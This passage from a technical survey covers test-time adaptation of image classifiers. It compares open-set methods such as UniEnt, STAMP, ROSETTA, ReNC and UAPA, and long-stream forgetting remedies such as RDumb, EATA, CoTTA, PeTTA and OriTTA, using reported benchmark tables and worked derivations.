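DODA, the part of AdaptOD that adapts during deployment, also describes outliers by a distribution, but a much simpler one. It starts with the average of the network's outputs on outliers from training and updates that average with each suspected outlier, using the formula given earlier. This avoids having to fill slots or choose between entries. The drawback is that one average has to represent every kind of outlier, whereas a bank can hold separate entries for different kinds, such as house numbers and brick walls.

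Miao and colleagues found that adapting on the filter's guesses worked about as well as adapting on true labels. The filter may have made few mistakes, or averaging may have made its mistakes harmless. These explanations lead to different predictions for a stream with few OOD inputs. If only 14% of the flagged inputs are really OOD, as in the earlier example where OOD inputs made up 1% of the stream, the "outlier" average would mostly describe known classes.

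In another experiment, Miao and colleagues gave DODA, AUTO and AdaODD increasing numbers of correctly labelled outliers, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, some of which had few training examples. All three kept improving with more outliers. DODA improved fastest, while AUTO and AdaODD performed poorly early in the stream, which Miao and colleagues attributed to differences between the ID images in training and those in the test. These differences remained even though correct labels removed the filter's mistakes.

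## STAMP and its successors: known classes that change while unknown classes appear

In most of the streams described so far, unknown classes appeared but the known classes kept their usual look. Fog changes how known classes look to a camera while unknown classes still appear. The detector should accept a blurred truck and the classifier should learn from it, but the detector should still reject an unfamiliar object in the same fog. Researchers call this problem open-set test-time adaptation. AUTO failed at it on CIFAR-100-C, where it ended up accepting the outliers and flagging the known objects.

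### Why one confidence threshold isn't enough

Suppose a classifier for animals and vehicles receives these four inputs (the probabilities are invented):

| Input | Kind | Top class probability | Right decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp truck | clean ID | 0.97 | accept |
| Blurred truck | ID with covariate shift | 0.55 | accept and learn from |
| Tractor | near OOD | 0.70 | reject |
| House number | far OOD | 0.35 | reject |

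A threshold of 0.60 gets both middle rows wrong, rejecting the blurred truck and accepting the tractor. Lowering it to 0.50 accepts both, and raising it to 0.75 rejects both. No threshold gets all four rows right, because blur and unfamiliarity both lower confidence.

The same confusion affects learning. The network can learn the most about blur from the blurred truck, but training it to be more confident about the tractor does harm. A confidence filter strict enough to exclude the tractor also excludes the blurred truck, leaving only the sharp truck, from which the network can learn almost nothing new.

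Adaptation can solve this if it restores more confidence on known objects than on unknown ones. If re-estimating the normalisation statistics raised confidence to 0.85 on the blurred truck but only to 0.72 on the tractor, a threshold of 0.80 would separate them. Most of the benchmarks below corrupt both ID and OOD images, as the DART tests did.

### Two earlier filters

Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), who are not the group behind DART, propose OSTTA in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*. The method compares the model's confidence on each input before and after adaptation, and trains only on inputs for which confidence has risen. Each training step averages over many inputs, so the model should become more confident on inputs that resemble most of the others and may become less confident on inputs that conflict with them.

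UniEnt, by Gao and colleagues, also trains on the inputs it suspects are outliers. Its filter uses a frozen copy of the original network to measure how similar each input's features are to the nearest class average from the training data. UniEnt fits two bell curves to the similarities in a batch and treats an input as ID if it more probably belongs to the curve with the higher mean. With *H* for entropy, the loss is

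> *L* = average *H* of suspected ID inputs − λ₁ × average *H* of suspected outliers − λ₂ × *H* of the average prediction

The last term stops the network from assigning every input to the same class.

A variant, UniEnt+, replaces the yes-or-no decision with π, the estimated probability that the input is ID. The weight on that input's entropy is then π − λ₁(1 − π). With λ₁ = 1, the weight is 0.8 for π = 0.9, −0.8 for π = 0.1 and 0 for π = 0.5, so inputs that are hard to classify as ID or OOD have little influence.

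Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, report results for all of these methods on the same network. They follow the set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which half of every batch is OOD:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen network | 81.73% | 0.779 | 53.25% | 0.606 |
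| Tent | 79.38% | 0.654 | 54.74% | 0.650 |
| OSTTA | 84.44% | 0.727 | 60.03% | 0.754 |
| Tent with UniEnt | 84.31% | 0.923 | 59.07% | 0.893 |
| Tent with UniEnt+ | 84.03% | 0.932 | 58.58% | 0.914 |

Accuracy here covers all the known images, whether or not a detector would have flagged them. OSTTA's filter lets adaptation improve the classifier, but on CIFAR-10-C OSTTA still detects outliers less well than the frozen network. UniEnt greatly improves detection because it also trains on the outliers. In the last three rows, accuracy falls slightly on both datasets as AUROC rises.

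### What STAMP lets into its memory

*STAMP* (stable memory replay; Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious and trains on a memory of 64 inputs instead of directly on the current batch. An input must pass two tests to enter the memory.

STAMP first makes 16 altered copies of the input and averages the adapted network's predictions on them, which tends to reduce overconfidence. It then admits the input only if

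- the averaged prediction has the same top class as the original network's prediction, and
- the entropy of the averaged prediction is below a fixed limit.

The first test relies on the original network, which never changes, so the adapted network's predictions alone can't determine what enters the memory. However, the original network classifies only 35.8% of the corrupted CIFAR-100 images correctly, and an image of a known class that it misclassifies can enter only if the adapted network makes the same mistake.

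The second test, which limits entropy, is much stricter on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, where it excludes very little. The limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.25 × ln 10 = 0.58, so the top class needs a probability of about 90% if the rest is spread evenly. The limit for CIFAR-100 is 0.9 × ln 100 = 4.14, close to the maximum possible entropy of 4.61. A prediction that gave one class 22% and divided the rest evenly among the other 99 would pass.

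When the memory is full, STAMP makes room by discarding an input from the class it has trained on most. It tracks this with a running average for each class:

> new frequency = 0.9 × old frequency + 0.1 × number of that class now in memory

If trucks have a frequency of 12 and the memory now holds 20 of them, the new frequency is 12.8. Without this rule, a long run of trucks could push the network towards predicting "truck" for everything. But a memory with 64 slots can't hold an example of each class when there are 100 classes.

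### How STAMP trains and rejects

STAMP lowers the entropy of the inputs in memory, with more weight on those that are already confident:

> loss = Σ *w*ᵢ*H*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(−*H*ᵢ)

The weights are part of what the network optimises, and this matters more than it might seem. Differentiating the loss with respect to the entropy of input *k* gives

> (*w*ₖ / Σ *w*ᵢ) × (1 + loss − *H*ₖ)

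The expression is negative when *H*ₖ exceeds 1 + loss, and training then raises the input's entropy. Take three inputs with entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.5. The loss is 0.41, so the threshold is 1.41, and training lowers the first two entropies and raises the third. STAMP can thus raise the entropy of some inputs, as UniEnt does, without first labelling any input as an outlier.

This may explain why such a loose entropy limit works on CIFAR-100. It lets uncertain inputs into the memory, where the loss can make the model even less certain about them. This effect should be rare on CIFAR-10, where inputs must have an entropy below 0.58 to enter. However, the loss raises the entropy of any input whose entropy is already high enough, whether it is a house number from an unknown class or a badly blurred truck from a known one.

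Two further measures keep the updates stable. Sharpness-aware minimisation steers training towards weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly, which makes training less sensitive to bad examples. The step size shrinks over the stream and reaches zero after 150 batches on CIFAR, about the length of one test run (10,000 images fill 156 batches of 64). A deployed stream has no known end, so an operator would need a different schedule. As in Tent, the updates change only the scale and shift parameters of normalisation layers.

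STAMP's final score for an input is the negative entropy of the averaged prediction. The system rejects any input that scores below a threshold the operator chooses.

### What the memory contributes

Yu and colleagues tested STAMP on streams that were 20% OOD, with four kinds of outlier for each CIFAR dataset. These are the averages over 15 corruptions:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC |
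| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen network | 57.3% | 0.663 | 35.8% | 0.520 |
| Re-estimated means and variances | 77.5% | 0.740 | 51.3% | 0.740 |
| Tent | 80.1% | 0.579 | 53.2% | 0.668 |
| Best other method in each column | 80.8% | 0.758 | 59.5% | 0.774 |
| STAMP | 81.6% | 0.809 | 62.3% | 0.847 |

On ImageNet-C, STAMP matched the accuracy of the best other method (46.4% with Places365 outliers) but had a higher AUROC (0.777 against 0.733). The comparison includes neither OSTTA nor UniEnt. The figures in the previous table were measured with a different network and a different OOD share, so they don't show which method is better.

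An ablation on CIFAR-100-C with house numbers as outliers separates the parts:

| Parts in use | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy minimisation on the current batch | 54.4% | 0.704 |
| With both stability measures | 59.2% | 0.708 |
| With stability measures and weighting, no memory | 59.3% | 0.777 |
| With stability measures and memory, no weighting | 61.5% | 0.751 |
| All parts | 63.7% | 0.821 |

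Removing the memory lowers accuracy by 4.4 points and AUROC by 0.044. Removing the weighting lowers accuracy less, by 2.2 points, but AUROC more, by 0.070. This fits the derivation above, in which the weighting pushes uncertain inputs away from confident ones.

The memory combines two admission tests, a class-balance rule, and the reuse of old inputs, but the ablation treats it as one part, so it is unclear which of these helps. The memory is no larger than a batch, so the benefit probably comes from choosing better inputs rather than from training on more of them.

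Without any outliers, STAMP's accuracy was 84.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 64.4% on CIFAR-100-C, the highest of all the methods tested on both. When Yu and colleagues varied the share of OOD inputs from 5% to 50%, the harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC stayed within a 2.5-point range for each kind of outlier. One would expect this stability from a method that learns mainly from accepted inputs.

### Why raising and lowering entropy conflict

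Zhao and colleagues argue that no filter is accurate enough for UniEnt's two opposing goals. On CIFAR-10-C, a two-curve filter sorted 74.7% of inputs correctly, and even the best possible entropy threshold, chosen using the true labels, sorted only 76.0% correctly. On ImageNet-C, the figures were 55.4% and 67.1%. If a filter misjudges a quarter of a batch of 200, UniEnt trains the network in the wrong direction on 50 inputs. UniEnt still improves detection because most inputs are sorted correctly, but the misjudged ones make the network worse at recognizing blurred known objects.

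Their second argument concerns how a network becomes more confident. Leaving aside a constant, its raw output for a class is

> length of the class's weight vector × length of the feature vector × cosine of the angle between them

The class weights stay fixed during adaptation, but the network can still raise its confidence by turning the features towards the right class or by making them longer. If the raw outputs for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.67. Doubling the length of the features without changing their direction gives 4, 2 and 0, and the probability rises to 0.87. Zhao and colleagues measured feature lengths on CIFAR-10-C with house-number outliers and found that entropy minimisation steadily increased them for all inputs. The network therefore became more confident about outliers as well as known objects.

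ROSETTA keeps the entropy loss for suspected ID inputs but adds a loss that turns their features towards a running average for the predicted class. For suspected outliers, it replaces entropy maximisation with a loss that shrinks the features. Shrinking all of an input's features in proportion lowers confidence without changing which class scores highest, at least if the constants are small. A known object wrongly flagged as an outlier should therefore be more likely to keep its class.

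The ablation, with Tent as the starting point, shows how much each loss contributes:

| Losses used | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Tent | 79.38% | 0.654 | 54.74% | 0.650 |
| Lower entropy on suspected ID inputs only | 85.04% | 0.818 | 59.30% | 0.861 |
| Also turn ID features | 85.66% | 0.856 | 60.88% | 0.860 |
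| Also shrink outlier features | 84.34% | 0.938 | 59.20% | 0.918 |

Turning the features improves accuracy on both datasets. Shrinking them improves detection but lowers accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.7 on CIFAR-100-C. ROSETTA therefore reduces the conflict between accuracy and detection but does not remove it. Its advantage over UniEnt is modest. In the main comparison on CIFAR-100-C, ROSETTA reaches 59.39% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.915, against 59.07% and 0.893 for UniEnt.

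The result also depends on the starting method. When Zhao and colleagues built on OSTTA, UniEnt+ detected outliers better than ROSETTA on both CIFAR datasets (AUROC of 0.974 against 0.961, and 0.954 against 0.931), although ROSETTA was more accurate. When they built on Tent, ROSETTA had the highest AUROC of the three on ImageNet-C, but only 0.574, and its FPR95 of 95.08% was no better than guessing.

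In segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, ROSETTA improved on Tent by at most 0.25 points on street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. UniEnt made little difference or slightly lowered the result.

### Letting the class centres move

*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReNC, a method that does not train on suspected outliers. It instead addresses the filter's use of outdated class averages. If fog has moved the features of every truck, the filter should no longer compare new trucks with the old average.

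ReNC is based on neural collapse, a regular pattern that class features form late in training. Features of the same class gather tightly around their average. Measured from the overall centre, every pair of class averages is separated by the same angle, which is 120° for three classes and just over 90° for 100. The classifier's weight vector for each class points towards that class's average, so ReNC can use the weight vectors as its initial class centres without access to training data.

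For each input, ReNC finds the nearest centre by cosine similarity. It splits the batch into two groups at the point that makes the similarities within each group most alike, and accepts the group closer to the centres. It then moves each centre:

> new centre = κ × old centre + (1 − κ) × average of the accepted features assigned to it

The more accepted inputs a class has in the batch, the smaller κ is and the further its centre moves. A class with no accepted inputs keeps its old centre, which matters for ImageNet, where a batch of 64 can't cover 1,000 classes. The network trains to be confident on accepted inputs, spread its predictions evenly over the classes, and bring features closer to their centres.

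Lin and colleagues use a stricter accuracy than the papers above, counting a known image only if the system accepts it and classifies it correctly. Half of each stream was OOD. These are the results on CIFAR-100-C:

| Outliers | UniEnt: ID accuracy | UniEnt: outliers rejected | ReNC: ID accuracy | ReNC: outliers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 20.05% | 94.48% | 48.87% | 97.74% |
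| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25.54% | 92.86% | 38.75% | 94.31% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 31.36% | 94.48% | 40.96% | 78.22% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 31.20% | 89.19% | 36.27% | 71.91% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 32.52% | 89.03% | 35.57% | 76.75% |

ReNC classified more known images correctly in every row, but it rejected fewer outliers in the last three. In those three rows, which method is better depends on the OOD share. With house numbers as the outliers and half the stream OOD, ReNC would classify 48 more known images correctly per 1,000 inputs and miss 81 more outliers. If both rates carried over to a stream with a 10% OOD share, it would classify 86 more known images correctly and miss 16 more outliers.

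Part of this difference may come from where each method sets its threshold, because accepting more inputs raises the first figure and lowers the second. AUROC would remove the effect of the threshold, but the paper compares the methods only at their own thresholds. Threshold choice might also explain why UniEnt looks so much weaker here than in its own paper, since a detector can rank inputs well and still have a badly placed threshold.

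Another possible cause is that ReNC's filter relies on centres that move towards the inputs it accepts, so accepting one house number makes the next easier to accept. The frozen network rejected 91.65% of house numbers, compared with ReNC's 78.22%, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. UniEnt avoids the problem by taking its similarities from a network that never changes.

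On ImageNet-C, the harmonic mean of ReNC's two rates was between 52.4% and 53.9%. ReNC led the best other method by between 7.4 and 19.6 percentage points. It led OSTTA by between 21.37 and 31.02 points, which the paper misleadingly describes as an improvement "from 21.37% to 31.02%".

Nearly all of the benefit comes from moving the centres. With all three losses, the harmonic mean on ImageNet-C with house numbers was 36.4% when the centres were fixed and 53.4% when they moved. The loss that pulls features towards moving centres gave 52.5% on its own, so making predictions more confident added very little.

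The evidence that neural collapse explains this is weaker. Lin and colleagues measured how far features spread around their class averages, where zero means full collapse, and found 0.17 for the CIFAR-10 network and 2.33 for the ImageNet one. Moving the centres helped more on ImageNet-C (17 to 22 points) than on CIFAR-10-C (2 to 11 points), even though the ImageNet network was much further from collapse. Updating outdated centres would probably help whether or not the features had collapsed.

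### Combining similarity with uncertainty

A blurred truck may have low confidence but still lie near the truck centre, so a filter that looks at both has a better chance of accepting it. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, build such a filter into a method called UAPA. It computes

> unfamiliarity(*x*) = λ × (1 − similarity to the nearest class) + (1 − λ) × uncertainty

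and treats the input as an outlier if the result reaches a fixed limit. The similarity comes from a frozen copy of the network, as in UniEnt. The uncertainty comes from the adapted network's raw outputs *h*:

> uncertainty = *K* / Σ (softplus(*h*_c) + 1)

where *K* is the number of classes and softplus, log(1 + *e*^*h*), turns every output into a positive number. Large raw outputs count as evidence for some class and so lower the uncertainty. UAPA then rescales the uncertainties in each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest almost 1.

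Unlike softmax confidence, this measure depends on the overall size of the raw outputs, which could help or hurt. Raw outputs of 2, 2 and 2 give each of three classes a probability of one third, and so do outputs of 8, 8 and 8, but the uncertainty is 0.32 in the first case and only 0.11 in the second. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that the number is not a calibrated estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

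Like UniEnt, UAPA lowers entropy on accepted inputs and raises it on suspected outliers, and it adds class centres. It collects the features of accepted inputs in a separate buffer for each class. After every ten batches that contain accepted inputs, it moves each centre a tenth of the way towards its buffer's average and empties the buffers. Training pulls accepted features towards their class's centre and pushes suspected outliers away from the nearest centre. Unlike ReNC, UAPA does not use the centres directly in its filter, so a badly placed centre affects the filter only through the network's uncertainty.

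With half of each batch OOD and Tent as the starting point, Hu and colleagues report:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C FPR95 | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C FPR95 | Tiny-ImageNet-C accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet-C FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniEnt | 84.34% | 37.25% | 59.01% | 57.17% | 34.45% | 91.53% |
| ROSETTA | 84.90% | 66.00% | 59.53% | 61.61% | 34.09% | 87.25% |
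| UAPA | 84.53% | 13.57% | 60.14% | 27.59% | 33.85% | 81.06% |

UAPA misses far fewer outliers than the others on the CIFAR datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, it has the best detection but the lowest accuracy of the three, so the trade-off between detection and accuracy remains.

The new filter accounts for about a fifth of the improvement over UniEnt. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with UniEnt's two-curve filter and kept everything else, the average FPR95 on the two CIFAR datasets rose from 20.58% to 25.90%, compared with 47.21% for UniEnt itself. The rest of the improvement comes mainly from the class centres and the losses that use them.

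The comparison with ROSETTA needs caution because its reported results differ between papers. On CIFAR-10-C, ROSETTA had an AUROC of 0.851 in Hu and colleagues' rerun but 0.938 in Zhao and colleagues' paper, with the same starting method. Their AUROCs for UniEnt nearly match (0.922 and 0.923). The two papers used different batch sizes, 100 and 200, which may affect ROSETTA more than UniEnt. Zhao and colleagues' best version of ROSETTA, built on EATA, had an FPR95 of 11.94% on CIFAR-10-C and 25.04% on CIFAR-100-C. Both figures are slightly better than UAPA's, and this version was also more accurate.

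None of the main comparisons in the three 2026 papers includes STAMP. Someone choosing between STAMP and UAPA would have to run both on the same network and stream.

### Unusual batches and near outliers

UniEnt, ReNC and UAPA judge an input partly by comparing it with the rest of its batch. UniEnt fits two curves even if every input is ID, and ReNC always splits the batch in two. UAPA's rescaling gives the most uncertain input in each batch a value near 1, however familiar it is, though the similarity term can outweigh this. STAMP's admission tests use fixed limits, so STAMP doesn't have to find outliers in a batch that has none.

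Hu and colleagues tested a related problem by filling each batch with a single class, as could happen when a fixed camera films the same kind of object for minutes at a time. With a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet-C, UAPA's accuracy fell from 28.53% on ordinary batches to 23.31% on single-class batches, losing most of its gain over the frozen network's 22.09%.

Near outliers remain the hardest case for all of these methods. Yu and colleagues treated 80% of the CIFAR classes as known and the other 20% as unknown, and corrupted the images of both. STAMP's AUROC was 0.694 on CIFAR-10 and 0.712 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.615 and 0.606 for the frozen network. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of split with another network. UAPA's AUROC was 0.643, compared with 0.622 for UniEnt, but its FPR95 was still 88.03%.

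## Long streams: how adapted models forget and what slows it

STAMP's test runs on CIFAR lasted only about 150 batches. A deployed model may keep updating for months, and a method that looks stable in a short test can, over a longer run, make the network lose almost everything it could originally do.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation methods on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times the usual length and equal to about three months of input from a camera that takes one picture per second. Every image belonged to a known class, so the results concern classification under covariate shift. The paper defines a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the frozen network.

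### Seven and a half million images

Each image in these streams has two corruptions, such as blur and noise. One slowly fades while the other grows stronger, and then a new corruption replaces the faded one. Press and colleagues chose the corruption strengths so that a frozen ResNet-50 kept roughly the same accuracy throughout a run, at 34%, 17% or 2% depending on the difficulty level, so a fall in an adapted model's accuracy comes from the adaptation and not from harder images. The 27 runs covered every combination of three difficulty levels, three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions.

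The comparison included two methods designed to prevent forgetting. EATA, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, penalises changes to important weights. CoTTA, by Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, learns from a slowly changing copy of the network and restores a few random weights at every step. Press and colleagues added a much simpler method, RDumb, which trains like EATA without the penalty and restores all the original weights every 1,000 steps. These are the accuracies:

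| Method | Usual stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen network | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimated means and variances | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

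The medium stream is about as difficult as the usual one. EATA without its penalty came second on the usual stream but was nearly useless on the medium one. Its accuracy on the usual stream showed no sign of this collapse. Re-estimating the means and variances never caused a collapse, because the estimates are computed afresh for each batch and errors don't accumulate.

RDumb works because the network adapts faster than it deteriorates. On corruptions set aside for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Within the range tested, resetting too often therefore reduced accuracy more than resetting too rarely. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

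A reset limits how long errors can build up, but adaptation can still do harm between resets. On the hard streams, a Swin transformer had an accuracy of 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% when frozen, so RDumb collapsed by Press and colleagues' definition. But RDumb helped another vision transformer on the medium streams, which reached 50.2%, compared with 42.0% when frozen and 38.5% with EATA.

Press and colleagues also found that the network's weights keep growing as it trains on its own confident predictions. This growth is a poor warning sign, because it became dramatic only after accuracy had collapsed.

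### How classes merge

In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) ran models through the same series of corruptions 20 times. A few classes dominated each batch, as they might for a fixed camera. One model used RoTTA, which trains on a class-balanced memory with a slowly averaged copy of the network. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 24.6% on the first pass, rose above the frozen network's 43.5% on the seventh and reached 70.3% on the twentieth. By then, it classified almost every animal as a deer and vehicles as airplanes.

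Hoang and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a two-class classifier. Each input is a single number drawn from one of two equally common bell curves, centred on 0 and 2 with standard deviation 1. The classifier assigns each input to the curve that fits it better, then shifts that curve towards the inputs assigned to it. The classifier stays accurate if nothing disturbs this process.

Hoang and colleagues then changed 10% of the correct pseudo-labels for the right-hand class to the left-hand class. These inputs lie around 2, so they pull the left-hand curve to the right. The model then assigns more of the right-hand class's inputs to that curve, which moves it further. In this simplest form of self-poisoning, one curve eventually covers all the inputs, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 + ¼ × 2² = 2. Classes merge more easily the closer they are, which fits the way RoTTA confused animals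 with other animals.

Their own method, PeTTA, monitors how far each class's average features have moved from their original position. It turns this distance into a number γ between 0 and 1 and sets

> pull towards the original weights = γ × maximum pull
>
> update rate = (1 − γ) × normal rate

At γ = 0.1, the network adapts at 90% of its normal rate with little pull, while at γ = 0.9 it hardly adapts and the pull is strong. Another loss term keeps its predictions close to those of the frozen network. On ImageNet-C, PeTTA's error averaged 60.5% over the 20 passes and was 60.2% on the last, compared with 82.0% for the frozen network.

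The frozen network's predictions seem to matter most. Without any of these protections, the average error was 93.4%. A constant pull towards the original weights reduced it only to 92.9%, while the loss based on the frozen predictions reduced it to 68.1% on its own. This loss requires an extra pass through the frozen network for every input. PeTTA also needs a small set of images like the original training data to measure how far the features have moved.

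Later results for PeTTA conflict. On the medium-difficulty streams of Press and colleagues, Hoang and colleagues report an accuracy of 36% for PeTTA and 25% for RDumb. On the same benchmark, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.0% for RDumb and 13.4% for PeTTA, which is below the frozen network's 16.8%.

Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting every 1,000 images, but the original resets every 1,000 steps of 64 images. If they ran it as described, it reset after about 16 steps and never had time to adapt. This could explain RDumb's poor result in their paper, but not PeTTA's collapse in the other paper.

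### Penalising changes to important weights

EATA adds this penalty to its training loss:

> *R* = Σ *ω*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ°)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, θᵢ° is its original value, and *ω*ᵢ is its importance. The sum covers only the weights that EATA updates, the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers. A weight's importance is its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions on ordinary ID images change when that weight changes. If one weight has an importance of 10 and another 0.1, moving the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1.

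The penalty takes little compute because EATA calculates the importances only once, before adaptation, from ID images that the network has labelled itself (*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, 2024). It also saves training steps by skipping inputs with high entropy and those whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones.

In Press and colleagues' table, the penalty lowers accuracy by two points on the usual stream, because it slows useful changes along with harmful ones. On the medium stream, it raises accuracy from 1.1% to 35.4%. But it doesn't prevent collapse everywhere. On Hoang and colleagues' ImageNet-C stream, EATA's error rose from 60.4% to 99.0% over the 20 passes. The penalty only increases the loss when the weights move away from their original values, and the rest of the loss can still outweigh it.

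### A teacher that changes slowly

CoTTA keeps two copies of the network. The student trains to match the teacher's predictions, and the teacher slowly follows the student:

> new teacher weights = 0.999 × old teacher weights + 0.001 × student weights

One bad update to the student therefore changes the teacher by only a thousandth as much. When the original network has low confidence in its prediction for an image, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of that image, which requires extra forward passes.

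The original network's share of the teacher's weights is multiplied by 0.999 at each step, so it halves about every 693 steps and falls to about 0.1% after 6,930. Press and colleagues' streams last about 117,000 steps. By the end, the teacher is an average of past students, all of which learned from past teachers. This averaging protects against sudden errors but doesn't stop slow drift.

Sójka and colleagues tested this by freezing the teacher. They trained a student on CoTTA's loss alone, without its other protections, and repeated the ImageNet-C stream 20 times:

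| Teacher | One pass | Twenty passes | Press and colleagues' stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowly averaged | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |

The student can improve on a frozen teacher because the two receive different versions of each image and the student must make its predictions agree across them. The teacher still makes mistakes on corrupted images, but it doesn't make more of them as the student changes. AdaND takes its pseudo-labels from frozen CLIP for the same reason.

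Freezing the teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. With CoTTA's other parts switched on and batches of 64, accuracy over 20 passes of ImageNet-C was 52.8% with the averaged teacher and 35.4% with the frozen one. But the frozen teacher did better on the stream from Press and colleagues, where accuracy was 26.3%, compared with 8.3% for the averaged teacher.

Averaging more slowly mostly delays forgetting. At a decay of 0.9999, the influence of old weights on the average halves about every 6,931 steps. Sójka and colleagues found that CoTTA with this decay did better than a frozen teacher over 20 passes but much worse by the end of 100. An operator would need to know how long the stream will last to choose the right decay.

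With batches of 64, RDumb averaged 53.3% over the five long streams, compared with 50.4% for the best frozen-teacher method. With batches of 10, the best frozen-teacher method averaged 48.8%, ahead of RDumb's 46.2%.

### Restoring weights at random

CoTTA also resets each of the student's weights to its original value with a small probability at every step. If that probability were 0.01, the chance that a weight is never reset in 100 steps would be 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so about 63% of the weights would be reset at least once. Far fewer would still have their original values at step 100, because a reset weight starts changing again at the next update.

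According to Press and colleagues, CoTTA restores each weight with probability 0.001 at each step, so it restores about 63% of the weights at least once in 1,000 steps. Over those steps, it makes on average as many individual restorations as one RDumb reset, which restores every weight once. Yet CoTTA's accuracy on the medium stream was 7.7%, compared with RDumb's 38.9%.

The two methods also train differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of restoration. But a full reset returns the network to a combination of weights known to work, while random restoration mixes a few old weights with many new ones. CoTTA also restores only the student. The teacher makes the final predictions, and restored values reach it only through a slowly updated average of the student's weights.

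Restoring weights more selectively doesn't solve the problem. PETAL, which *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes as a successor to CoTTA, uses Fisher information to choose which weights to restore. In Sójka and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was 13.1% on the stream from Press and colleagues, again below the frozen network's.

### Replay when similar inputs arrive together

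On Hoang and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C stream, CoTTA and EATA both had errors of about 82% on the first pass, almost twice the frozen network's error. Slow forgetting can't explain errors this early. The likely cause is that both methods re-estimate the network's means and variances from each batch, and these estimates are skewed when most of the batch comes from one class, such as trucks.

RoTTA's 24.6% error on the same pass shows how much replay from a class-balanced memory can help. RoTTA stores similar numbers of inputs from each predicted class and trains on those instead of the latest batch. It also estimates the means and variances more carefully, so the improvement isn't due to the memory alone.

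The memory didn't prevent RoTTA's later collapse, probably because it balances predicted classes rather than true ones. Once the network classifies horse images as deer, they take up some of the deer slots, and the horse slots keep old inputs or receive images misclassified as horses. AUTO's memory of one example per class and STAMP's memory of 64 inputs also rely on predicted classes. Replay also takes storage and computation, since the network has to process old inputs again.

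### One input per class, and a reset when classes merge

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, October 2026) introduced OriTTA, which uses a similar memory to decide when to reset. OriTTA adapts to one input at a time and doesn't need batch statistics. Before deployment, it fills each class's slot with a generated image that the original network assigns to that class with high confidence. A real input then replaces the image in the slot of its predicted class if the prediction has low enough entropy.

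OriTTA regularly trains on some of the stored inputs, moving their features towards target points calculated from the original network. This protects classes that haven't appeared for a long time. Each stored input keeps the label it had when it entered the memory. If OriTTA predicted these labels again before training, a deteriorating network could spread its errors through the whole memory.

OriTTA uses the same memory to trigger resets. It periodically reclassifies all the stored inputs, without changing their labels, and calculates the largest share assigned to any one class. This share should be about 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with 1,000. If it exceeds 25%, OriTTA restores the original weights and the artificial images. A long run of trucks can't trigger a reset through its length alone, because the memory has only one slot for trucks.

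Hwang and colleagues tested this alarm on SAR, a method that already resets itself when the average entropy of its predictions falls too low. They used ImageNet-C and presented all images of a class together:

| Method | Accuracy | Resets per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EATA | 7.6% | none |
| RDumb (here, EATA with a reset every 64,000 images) | 28.6% | 11 |
| SAR with its own alarm | 21.6% | about 9,000 |
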